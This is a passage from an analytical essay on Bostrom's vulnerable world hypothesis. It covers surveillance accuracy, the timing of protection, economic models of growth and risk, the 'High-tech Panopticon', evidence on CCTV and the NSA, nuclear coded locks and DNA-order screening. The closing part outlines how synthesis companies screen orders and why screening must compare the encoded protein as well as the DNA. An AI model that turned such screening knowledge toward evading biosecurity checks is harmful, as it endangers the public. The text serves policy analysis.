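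What happens to the people who are flagged also matters a great deal. Bostrom mentions a milder policy in which weak suspects only lose access to the equipment and materials needed for the weapon. Refusing someone a DNA synthesizer harms them much less than imprisoning them, so a society could tolerate many more false alarms, especially if people could appeal. But this policy works only if the weapon requires something that suppliers can refuse to provide, so it would again fail for weapons made from glass and batteries.

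Restricting access also reduces the harm of false alarms. If only 10,000 people are capable and the authorities test nobody else, a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate produces ten innocent suspects instead of 8 million. The ratio of innocent suspects to plotters does not improve, because plotters are just as rare among the 10,000, but investigators can interview ten people carefully. They cannot do that for 8 million, especially if the 0.1 per cent is a daily rate, which would produce 8 million new suspects every day.

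### What makes a plot easy to catch

Whether a control can reach the necessary accuracy depends on Bostrom's three factors: time to deploy, observability and likeness to permitted conduct.

The longer a plot takes, the more chances the police have to notice it. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a plot in any given week. They will then catch 99.6 per cent of plots that take a year, but only 34 per cent of those that take four weeks. These catch rates are somewhat too high, because a plot that the police miss in the first few weeks is probably better hidden than most. In the easiest version of Bostrom's scenario, somebody can make a bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the police would have to notice and arrive that same afternoon.

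The weekly chance that the police detect a plot depends on how easy it is to see. Doubling that chance from 10 to 20 per cent raises the share of four-week plots that they catch from 34 to 59 per cent. A large team, a heavy electricity bill or an order for unusual parts all make a plot easier to see. But false alarms are more common when the activity resembles something many people do legally. Few people have a legal reason to enrich uranium, so an investigator who finds an unregistered enrichment plant already knows a lot. Finding somebody growing bacteria tells the investigator very little, because many people have a legal reason to do it.

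Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of today's surveillance technology could plausibly stabilize much of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities. This is believable for weapons that take months of conspicuous work. But he doesn't estimate how many plots such a state would miss, and it could easily miss too many when the activities are quick, private and ordinary-looking.

### Arriving in time

Even a control that meets all these requirements protects nobody until it is running. Suppose a dangerous technology has spread, and until protection is in place there is a 1 per cent chance each month that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 21 per cent if protection takes 24 months, and 16.5 per cent if it takes 18. A catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of eight billion people would kill 1.2 billion, so having protection six months earlier would save nearly 60 million lives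 in expectation.

Bostrom uses the idea of a monthly risk to answer scientists who say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't. He argues that each scientist probably has some effect on when the discovery is made, and that even a month could be important in some cases. He adds that if a scientist's work had no effect on the timing, it would be a waste of time and resources anyway.

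Delaying the danger by six months is as good as speeding up the protection by six months only if people keep working on the protection during the delay. If nobody starts until the danger appears, the delay postpones the protection too, and the dangerous interval is as long as before. This is a reason to combine any slowdown with a definite programme of protective work.

Lead time is the interval between when people can clearly see a vulnerability and when they need the protection to be working. Bostrom imagines a blogger posting a clever way for anybody to turn a leading biology laboratory's published result into a weapon of mass destruction. The lead time might then be hours or days. It could even be negative if people deny the danger until too late, or if officials cannot explain it without spreading the recipe. A surveillance system of the kind he describes would take many years to build,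 on top of the time needed to win political support, so he considers building such systems in advance and keeping them on standby.

International controls may need even more warning. Somebody has to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom contrasts the successful agreement to protect the ozone layer with the poor record on global warming. The ozone agreement shows that states can sometimes act together on a global danger, but we can infer little from it about whether they could do so within months.

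The delay between discovery and deployment makes the timing worse. An inventor may have a working detector long before legislators authorize its use, factories make enough units and inspectors learn to interpret the readings. Partial deployment also limits q. A tool that stops 99 per cent of attempts where it is installed, but covers only 90 per cent of the places where people could make the attempt, stops about 89 per cent overall if attempts are spread evenly. Plotters who know which places it misses will go there, so the figure could be much lower. Bostrom concludes that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to neither control its citizens nor prevent misuse in some equally reliable way.

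### Whether faster progress brings protection sooner

If the danger lies in the wait between a weapon and the protection against it, one answer is to speed up all invention. The forum essay that defined an antidote by its relative cost argues that, provided every dangerous invention has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing more balls at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives no later than the danger, and drawing faster shortens any time spent without the antidote.

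Drawing more balls at once helps very little unless the handfuls are very large. If the urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote, and people draw them one at a time in random order, the black ball comes out before the antidote in half of all cases. If they draw ten at a time, the black ball comes out in an earlier handful than the antidote in about 45 per cent of cases. This small improvement exists only if drawing both in the same handful counts as safe, which ignores the time needed to deploy the antidote.

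Doubling the pace of everything could help more. If it cuts the wait for protection from 24 months to 12, the risk in the earlier example falls from 21 to 11 per cent. However, faster research doesn't speed up legislation. If the 24 months consist of 6 months of research and 18 months of legislation and installation, doubling the pace of research alone cuts the wait only to 21 months and the risk to 19 per cent. Faster research can even make matters worse. Suppose a dangerous invention is 20 years away and a treaty against it takes 15 years, so the treaty is ready five years early. If research goes twice as fast and diplomacy doesn't, the invention appears after 10 years and the treaty is five years late. At 1 per cent a month, the risk over those five years is 45 per cent.

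*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) formalizes the case for speed. It concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, which is a worse outcome than Bostrom's devastation. In the paper's simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving for ever is exp(−X), where X is the sum of all the yearly risks. Each level of technology contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years civilization spends at it, so moving through the levels faster makes each contribution smaller. For example, a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.5 per cent a year has a 39 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it lasts a century and a 22 per cent chance if it lasts 50 years.

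Acceleration cannot reduce the chance of survival in this model. If the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, acceleration brings safety sooner. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain without acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make the risk fall fast enough for survival to be possible, but a temporary one cannot. Stopping progress altogether makes catastrophe certain in the long run, because any constant yearly risk, however small, accumulates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the conditions of 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again.

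They acknowledge that the model gives no reason to think the risk will ever fall, and that it covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the risk speeds up together. They illustrate the need for balance with an example in which the danger at time t is a technology index multiplied by a safety index. The technology index grows as (1 + t)^k, while the safety index shrinks the danger as 1/(1 + t)² whatever happens to technology. If k is below 1, the total risk is finite and civilization may survive. If acceleration pushes k above 1, the total becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. Treaties and inspectorates look a lot like the safety index, because new inventions don't much affect how fast they improve.

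### Growth and the willingness to pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner deal with the first limit by adding a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. While people are poor, an extra pound of consumption is worth a lot to them and the planner does nothing. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and there is a better future to protect, so the planner spends more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and later falls, which the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get rich. Civilization has a chance of lasting for ever only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough, which requires γ, the measure of that decline, to exceed 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from economics.

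In an illustrative simulation where today's risk is about 0.1 per cent a year, the risk peaks in roughly 25 years, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap that puts technology ten years ahead raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because ten years at 0.1 per cent a year carry little risk. If a safety agency failed to keep up with the leap, and this caused one additional year at a risk of 2 per cent, the leap would do more harm than good.

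The planner also needs safety measures that work. The paper's measures include bans on risky production processes and spending on services such as pandemic detection, and the model assumes that enough sacrifice will always reduce the risk. But a ban works only if somebody can find and stop the people who break it. Growth may make people willing to pay for control, but a rich society without governance-enabling tools may be unable to reduce some risks by spending money, which is a reason to develop those tools.

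Aschenbrenner's early draft of the theory, which he wrote alone, was more guarded in one respect. He suggested that we may live in a "time of perils", when we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety, and that faster growth would at first increase the danger. He also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

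It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "state risk", or from inventing it, which they call "transition risk". If each new experiment carries the same risk however many others are going on, acceleration brings the experiments forward without changing the total risk, while stagnation avoids the later experiments. If hurried scientists take more chances, acceleration increases the total risk. The paper represents this by letting the yearly risk rise with the pace of invention to the power ζ. Without a policy response, doubling the pace multiplies the risk per invention by 2^(ζ−1), which doubles it when ζ is 2 and leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1. In their model, a planner's policy response considerably widens the range of cases in which acceleration helps.

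They compare transition risk to drawing balls from Bostrom's urn. The comparison fits "surprising strangelets", where the experiment itself is the danger, but it fits "easy nukes" less well. The recipe for such a weapon would stay dangerous for as long as people knew it and had no protection, which makes it mostly a state risk. Faster progress would help if it led to a protection sooner. If policing is the only possible protection, it would have to continue forever at any rate of growth.

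In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, people do not have to choose between higher consumption and greater safety. This usefully corrects the assumption that stagnation is perfectly safe, but it does not rule out that growth is already above the safest rate.

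### Replies to the case for speed

The most damaging reply is that no single planner makes these decisions. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, Carl Shulman objected that states may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, no matter how much their citizens consume. If states could cooperate and understood the trade-offs well, the world could already have very low risk and high consumption. This objection seems right for a "safe first strike", where making both sides richer does not in itself make either trust the other. Wealth might still reduce risks that come mainly from a shortage of money, such as poor disease monitoring.

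*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the same problem of coordination and adds one about timing. It considers the possibility that a very powerful AI system acquires fixed values before anyone realizes that growing consumption increases the risk. People might then never take the precautions that the Kuznets curve relies on. Growing richer over several generations is also a poor defence against something that might happen in the next ten years. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why many of the graphs in the early draft covered hundreds of years, when discussions of AI risk mostly consider periods of 20 to 100 years.

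Another objection, raised by a commenter in the forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, is that stagnation might be better than continuing if today's risk is low and a very high peak lies ahead. Suppose the risk is 0.01 per cent a year now, and getting past the peak carries a 50 per cent chance of destruction. A stagnant civilization would take about 6,900 years to accumulate the same risk, so stagnation looks attractive to anyone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only the chance of surviving indefinitely, which is zero under stagnation, so part of this disagreement is about how much the very distant future matters.

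The case for general acceleration therefore depends on safety keeping pace, and controls that need laws, treaties and public trust are among the things most likely to fall behind. This does not show that slowing everything down would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI capable of transforming society may arrive soon.

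In 2025 the research organization Forethought proposed applying this idea to AI by speeding up its protective uses. This avoids the main weakness of general acceleration, because it can bring protection forward without bringing every danger forward. For instance, an AI system that distinguished honest laboratories from dangerous ones more accurately than human reviewers might reduce both missed plots and false alarms. But some protective uses could also help attackers, since a system that recognizes suspicious orders might help somebody design one that looks innocent.

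AI would probably shorten research more than it would shorten legislation. In the example with 6 months of research and 18 months of legislation and installation, cutting the research to one month reduces the risk from 21 to about 17 per cent. If the legislators also started a year before the danger appeared, and the researchers finished their month's work in the meantime, the world would be exposed for only 6 months and the risk would be about 6 per cent.

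## Universal surveillance as a general protection

A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA protects only against weapons that need ordered DNA, and somebody has to recognize the danger before the system can be designed. Constant surveillance of everyone would avoid the first limit, because police who can see whatever people do with their hands have a chance of stopping an attack that uses glass and batteries as well as one that uses a virus. Bostrom considers several specific countermeasures, including secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and more careful risk assessment, but thinks only surveillance points towards a general solution.

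Surveillance only partly avoids the second limit. Someone still has to teach the software the signs that a new weapon is being made, preferably without publishing how to make it. If the software runs on central servers, only a few engineers need to know these signs. The signs are harder to keep secret if many people have to check what the software finds.

### How the High-tech Panopticon would work

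Bostrom calls the monitoring necklace in his scenario a "freedom tag". He chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. People may take it off only in places where other sensors can see them well enough, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles, so the authorities would still be watching them.

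Any loss of picture from a tag would have to trigger an alarm, because a plotter could cover the lens. Police would then also have to respond to ordinary faults. If each of 8.3 billion tags failed once every five years, about 4.5 million would fail every day, and someone would have to check on each wearer quickly. Overlapping sensors would reduce the number of visits but add to the cost.

When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to one of several large monitoring stations, where a "freedom officer" watches on several screens and listens through headphones. The number of officers needed depends mainly on how often the software raises an alarm. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day, the stations would receive about 8.3 million alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1.4 million hours and require about 170,000 officers working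 eight-hour shifts. If the software flagged everyone once a day, the stations would need about 170 million officers.

Bostrom also suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the checking. The system would send an anonymized feed to 100 people chosen at random, and forward it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. This could work well when the signs are fairly clear. Suppose each viewer independently objects to 5 per cent of innocent scenes and 20 per cent of real plots. The panels would forward only about 3 per cent of the innocent scenes and nearly all the plots. If a plot looked so ordinary that each viewer had only a 10 per cent chance of objecting, a panel would forward it 55 per cent of the time. Unless the recipe was already public, showing a real plot to a panel would also teach 100 strangers how to make the weapon.

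A worried officer can question the wearer or send someone to investigate, but an arrest follows only if the wearer ignores repeated warnings. This would be a humane way to treat a shoplifter, but it gives a bomb maker time to finish. Plotters could also learn from warnings which movements attract attention, and rehearse harmless variations until officers no longer contacted them. To stop mass killers, officers would have to watch some suspects silently and act against others without warning, which would make their mistakes much worse for innocent people.

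To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Software and human overseers monitor the officers. These features limit what an honest officer sees, though a government that controlled the servers might be able to turn them off.

In a smaller version, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. Bostrom suggests this as an alternative to imprisoning large numbers of innocent people. It would be much cheaper and would leave most people alone, but it would catch only people the authorities already suspected. Suppose the list covered 1 per cent of humanity, or 83 million people, and included 90 per cent of the plotters. Even with perfect tags, one plotter in ten would escape notice, which is far too many if a million people can use the weapon. Bostrom suggests that somebody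 might destroy a city because of delusions, for revenge or to see what would happen, and some people with such motives would give the authorities no reason to list them.

### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is an illustration, and he doesn't break it down into equipment, computing and staff. Monitoring 8.3 billion people at that rate would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. If world GDP is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, that is 0.97 per cent, so the claim is only just true. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices for the same services in poorer countries, world GDP is roughly $210 trillion and the share is about 0.55 per cent. Market rates are more appropriate for cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, and purchasing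 power parity for officers' wages. When the paper appeared in 2019, monitoring 7.7 billion people at $140 each would have cost about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market rates, so Bostrom may have been using purchasing power parity.

Countries differ widely from the average. Where income per head is $700 a year, a $140 tag would cost a fifth of a person's annual income. Richer countries would have to pay for tags in poorer ones, since a general protection has to cover both.

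Whether surveillance is worth a trillion dollars a year depends on the size of the danger. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at 1.2 billion deaths. If surveillance reduced the yearly chance of a disaster that size from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would save about 11 million lives a year in expectation, at roughly $100,000 each. If the chance started at only 0.01 per cent, the same tenfold reduction would cost about $10 million per life. These figures don't include the loss of privacy.

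Bostrom argues that at $140 per person the system would plausibly save money even without preventing a catastrophe. It might nearly eliminate many crimes, so governments could spend less on police, courts and prisons, and people who trusted each other more might do more business together. But these savings depend on using the tags against ordinary crime, and he says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A government that kept the system that narrow would lose most of the savings.

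Leong's (2020) forum post, *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, proposes a narrow system that looks only for threats above a certain scale. A commenter replied that governments would soon lobby to use it against conventional terrorism too. This seems likely, particularly if they were relying on the system to save money. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, assumes broad surveillance and suggests changing the law to suit it. It argues that if the police can catch every offence, fewer acts should be illegal, and proposes ending the war on drugs first.

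### The argument for watching everyone

Bostrom doesn't number the steps of his argument, but they are roughly these:

1. There may be a technology that makes it easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction, and some of them would use it.
2. Governments cannot rely on secrecy, control of materials or deterrence to stop them.
3. Governments would therefore need to intercept almost every attempt.
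4. To do that, they would have to watch people everywhere, including in states that don't want to watch their citizens.

Anyone who accepts the Friendly World Hypothesis will doubt that such a technology exists. Nielsen, who coined the name, implicitly believed the hypothesis for most of his life. He thinks it was a sensible default when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the past century of science should make us seriously consider that it may be wrong.

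One of his reasons is the cost of nuclear weapons. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000. Modern weapons cost less. Nielsen uses an estimate by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to calculate that an American B83 bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including development and testing. So the energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive. This removes one reason for assuming that there can't be an easier way to make one, though it doesn't show that there is.

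Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know about fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a chemist with a little oxygen and a strong spark might start a fire that spread across the planet. He hasn't done the detailed calculations. Even if they worked out, the example wouldn't show how common such dangers are, because he designed it to be dangerous. It does suggest that people could live in a vulnerable world for a long time without suspecting it.

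Disagreement about the Friendly World Hypothesis affects how strong the case for surveillance is, but doesn't settle it. Bostrom says the strength of the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Someone who puts that probability at 5 per cent should give this reason about a tenth as much weight as someone who puts it at 50 per cent.

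One can also doubt that people would use the technology. Very few people want mass destruction. Some of those who threaten it want something else, so governments could bargain with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake may be too isolated or incompetent to achieve it. People already have ways to kill on a large scale, yet they rarely use them. Perhaps such attacks are harder than they look, or police work is better than we think.

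Bostrom replies that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them. Their failure is reassuring only while such weapons remain hard to make. In the "easy nukes" scenario, even incompetent attackers could succeed. The scarcity of capable attackers matters much more for weapons that take a skilled team a year to build. It is a good reason to expect fewer attempts with those weapons than a count of angry people would suggest.

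### Whether weaker controls could be enough

Governments have often failed to keep dangerous knowledge secret. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment somebody produces it, but the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Several American agencies tried and failed to block strong encryption. Scientists' debate over whether to publish certain bird flu results drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Bostrom, who collects these cases, admits that they may be unrepresentative, because nobody would hear about a secret that governments had kept.

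Controlling materials has worked better. A physicist worked out the design of Ted Taylor's simple bomb after reading the interview, but the bomb needed about a dozen kilograms of plutonium-oxide powder. Nielsen points out that nobody knows an easy way to make the powder and that an international treaty controls its distribution. Controlling the material could therefore still protect people even after the design was no longer secret.

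A commenter on Leong's post proposed regulating synthetic biology somewhat like guns, with sellers keeping records of each transaction. She didn't expect this to work for cyber weapons, because people can develop them on any computer. Leong replied that limited surveillance works decently for guns but would probably break down once somebody could kill tens of thousands or millions of people. The number of deaths matters less than he suggests. A nuclear bomb can kill hundreds of thousands, yet controlling its materials has worked fairly well. Such controls would fail against a weapon made from ingredients that are already everywhere. The case for universal surveillance therefore rests on inventions of that kind, and nobody knows how many the urn contains.

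Even there, a government would need other protection in case the surveillance missed something. A system that appeared to work could make this protection harder to fund, because ministers might see little point in stockpiling vaccines against attacks that the police were supposed to prevent. An undiscovered flaw in the surveillance would then do far more harm. Governments wouldn't inevitably neglect other protection, since wearing seat belts doesn't obviously make people drive more recklessly, but a budget is easier to cut when the danger seems to have gone away.

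### Unwilling states and dangerous ones

Bostrom compares a state that refuses to prevent catastrophic misuse, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He would make the comparison even if the first state's government were otherwise admirable.

Universal coverage is much more important for a pathogen that could kill billions than for a nuclear bomb. If one person in a million is willing to attack, a country of five million people that refuses to use the tags would contain about five potential attackers. If each could release such a pathogen, five would be more than enough to devastate civilization. If each could instead make one nuclear bomb, they might destroy five cities, and they would have to smuggle the bombs past surveillance to attack other countries.

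Bostrom thinks effective global governance could make reluctant states take part. He says that, for the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He isn't recommending this. The hypothesis is only about whether the world can prevent devastation, so any reasons to care whether the system is legitimate must come from outside it.

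Domestic surveillance also does little against a dangerous state, because a government could exempt its own weapons laboratories. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance. He notes that strengthening one could in theory make the other less likely, and that leaders with powerful surveillance systems could be more prone to foolish decisions about risky technologies. They could equally be less prone to such decisions, but the argument includes no reason to expect this.

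### What Bostrom concludes

If all the steps hold, they give what Bostrom calls a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason in favour that other reasons may outweigh. He does not judge the overall balance. He barely discusses the drawbacks until the end of the paper, partly because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer from this that the drawbacks are weak.

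The press sometimes missed this distinction. Shortly after Bostrom's TED talk in April 2019, Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell described him as arguing for mass surveillance in an article titled *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. But he told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said a general capacity to protect civilization would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and a way to resolve the worst global coordination problems. He also acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

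Nielsen thinks the Panopticon is worth considering mainly if the vulnerable world hypothesis is highly likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He isn't sure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and he suspects there are other solutions, though he doesn't name any. His condition is a sensible guide to when people should accept such a system, but governments that wait until the technology is imminent probably won't have time to build one. If they start earlier, they will have much weaker evidence that they need it.

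### What existing surveillance has prevented

Nobody has run a system like the Panopticon, so the available evidence comes from weaker ones. The largest body of research concerns closed-circuit television (CCTV). Piza, Welsh and colleagues reviewed it for the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention in *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (2018) and later published a journal version, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019). They pooled 76 studies and found that cameras reduced crime by 13 per cent on average, according to Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*.

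The cameras tended to reduce property, vehicle and drug crime, but had no significant effect on violent crime. The largest and most consistent reductions were in car parks. Schemes with active monitoring did better than passive ones, which is mildly encouraging for the Panopticon, since it depends on somebody responding while an act is in progress.

The evidence for the 13 per cent figure has weaknesses. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) counts only 12 of the review's 34 British evaluations as tests of CCTV alone. The other 22 combined it with measures such as better lighting or security guards, which may have produced some of the effect. The research organization 3ie rates its confidence in the review by Piza and colleagues as low.

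The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists a 2009 review of 44 studies that compared changes in crime in places with CCTV and in control areas. Crime fell by 16 per cent overall and by 51 per cent in car parks, but the effects elsewhere were small and not statistically significant. Another review on the list found reductions of 24 to 28 per cent in public streets and urban subway stations, mostly in property crime, but no effect in parking facilities. The reviews disagree about where cameras work best, but none found that CCTV prevents nearly all crime.

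These results also weaken Bostrom's claim that the Panopticon would pay for itself, which assumes that it would nearly eliminate many crimes. A tag worn everywhere could do much better than a fixed camera, and a hood wouldn't hide an assailant's identity. But if many violent people act without thinking about cameras, officers would have to predict an assault or arrive within seconds to stop it. Otherwise the tag would help convict the attacker, which is useful but doesn't save the cost of a court or a prison.

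### Telephone records and terrorism

The United States has tried mass surveillance more directly against terrorism. The National Security Agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls made by nearly all Americans, and kept the records for five years. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, published a review of the programme. According to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, the Board had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with the review's conclusions.

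The Board also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. According to the passage that Threatpost quotes, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect in seven years. The Board reviewed past cases and did not run an experiment, but it examined whether the bulk records had added anything to the investigations, which is the right question for anyone deciding whether to keep such a programme.

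Seven years without a success is weaker evidence about rare attacks. A programme that stops one attack every ten years on average has about a 50 per cent chance of stopping none in seven years. The Board's findings make it unlikely that the programme was stopping an attack every year, but they do not rule out that it would have stopped one eventually. They do show that its supporters had no clear success to point to after the government had collected a huge number of records about innocent people.

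The records were also much less informative than a freedom tag, because they showed who had called whom but not what anyone said or did. A lone plotter who told nobody would have made no suspicious calls, but the tag might record that person handling the materials, so the programme's failure does not show that the tag would fail. It does show that investigators can collect information about nearly everyone and still have little that they need, which is a good reason to demand evidence that the tag's software would recognize a plot.

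### From thieves to mass killers

CCTV statistics mostly describe people who can be deterred by the threat of getting caught. Somebody who notices a camera may decide not to steal a car, so crime can fall even if no officer is watching. Punishment doesn't deter members of the apocalyptic residual, so a camera helps against them only if somebody recognizes the plot and stops it in time. Figures on car theft don't measure how often this would happen. The lack of an effect on violent crime is a warning, but it doesn't measure this directly either, because an attack with an engineered pathogen may take months of preparation, while a fight outside a pub takes almost none.

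Terrorists are a closer comparison, since some are willing to die. But even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were very small by the standards of the vulnerable world hypothesis, as Bostrom notes. A surveillance programme might be too expensive and too intrusive to be worth using against attacks of that size, yet be worth using against one that could kill a billion people. The higher stakes make a successful system more valuable, but they don't make it more likely to succeed.

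Artificial intelligence could remove one of the main limits on older systems, the need for people to watch the screens. Bostrom expects cheaper cameras and computing, together with software that interprets video, to make the Panopticon affordable. If software can do the watching, every camera becomes actively monitored, which the CCTV research suggests would help. However, Crime Prevention Victoria, an Australian state government body, noted in its summary of the 2019 review that nobody had yet tested the effectiveness of some emerging monitoring technologies. Cheaper monitoring alone would also not be enough, because the software would still have to tell a disguised plot from ordinary activity.

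A government could measure directly how often the system missed plots by paying people to attempt harmless imitations of them while the officers worked as usual. To be 95 per cent confident that the system missed fewer than one plot in 10,000, the government would need to see it catch all of about 30,000 independent attempts. The testers would also have to be as inventive as the real plotters, and they could only imitate weapons that somebody had already thought of.

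## Controls at the point of access

A chokepoint is a step that a dangerous activity requires and that only a few suppliers control. These suppliers can check who wants access and turn some people away, so a government has less need to watch everyone. Most people never notice the checks. With fewer people able to attack, the police and other later controls don't have to be as reliable.

A chokepoint works best when there are few suppliers, because a plotter will look for the most careless one. The plotter must also have no easy substitute, suppliers must be able to tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one, and no copies of the capability should exist outside the controlled channel. Weapons-grade plutonium meets these conditions fairly well, while the glass and batteries used in "easy nukes" meet none of them. Few plants make plutonium, only highly enriched uranium can readily replace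 it, hardly anyone has an innocent reason to buy several kilograms, and governments guard most of the existing stock.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters the right code. The person who holds the code need not be the person who holds the weapon. The United States wanted these locks because it had stationed many of its weapons with allied forces in Europe. By one account, American inspectors visiting bases in Germany and Turkey found aircraft on the runway with working nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

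In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all the weapons that the United States had placed or would place with NATO commands, including those in the hands of American troops. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records the decision and refers to a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

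1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

He thought existing safeguards already did the first of these, at least in part. Making a stolen weapon useless would take more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. He concluded that the government could quickly fit simpler locks to all the nuclear weapons it had placed in Europe for about $23 million, but he considered how many to lock a policy question for Kennedy. He recommended work on better locks for future weapons, whatever Kennedy decided.

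Engineers later solved much of the problem of theft. By the 1980s, the most advanced locks on nuclear weapons disabled the weapon if someone entered too many wrong codes or tried to bypass the lock, and only the factory could repair it. Specialists believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not set it off. The thief could still try to build another bomb from the plutonium.

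A lock does not protect against the people who hold its code. Wiesner noted that officials could always give the combination to the American custodian in the field, which would leave the weapon as ready, and as well controlled, as it had been without a lock. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American land-based missiles, may have set the launch codes at all Minuteman silos to eight zeroes so that crews could fire more quickly. The former launch officer Bruce Blair said so in a 2004 memo cited by AMU Edge, a site run by American Military University. If he was right, the locks gave almost no protection.

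The officers' worry was reasonable, because a locked weapon is useless if the code doesn't arrive, and an enemy might attack the communications first. For similar reasons, the US Navy relied for decades on procedures involving several keys and most of a submarine's crew. Locks were also slow to reach weapons on land. During a quarrel between two NATO members in 1974, the American defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks.

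Even so, a government that locks its own weapons has two unusual advantages that a company selling DNA to strangers lacks. It makes every weapon itself, and it doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, because the correct code is enough to unlock a weapon.

### How a company screens a DNA order

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a synthesis company as text and receive a vial of DNA within days. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical set of instructions. Companies that screen their orders do roughly the following:

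1. The customer submits a sequence, along with a name, an institution and often a purpose.
2. The company checks that the customer and the institution are genuine and that the purpose makes sense.
3. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags any match above a set threshold.
4. A reviewer examines the flagged order and may ask the customer for more information.
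5. The company ships the order, delays it or refuses it.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that screening tools translate the DNA in an order into protein and compare the protein as well as the DNA. They need to do both because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and 61 of the 64 possible triplets encode one of only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several triplets. With an average of about three triplets each, a stretch of 20 amino acids has around 3.5 billion possible DNA sequences. Software that compared only the DNA with known sequences would miss most of them.

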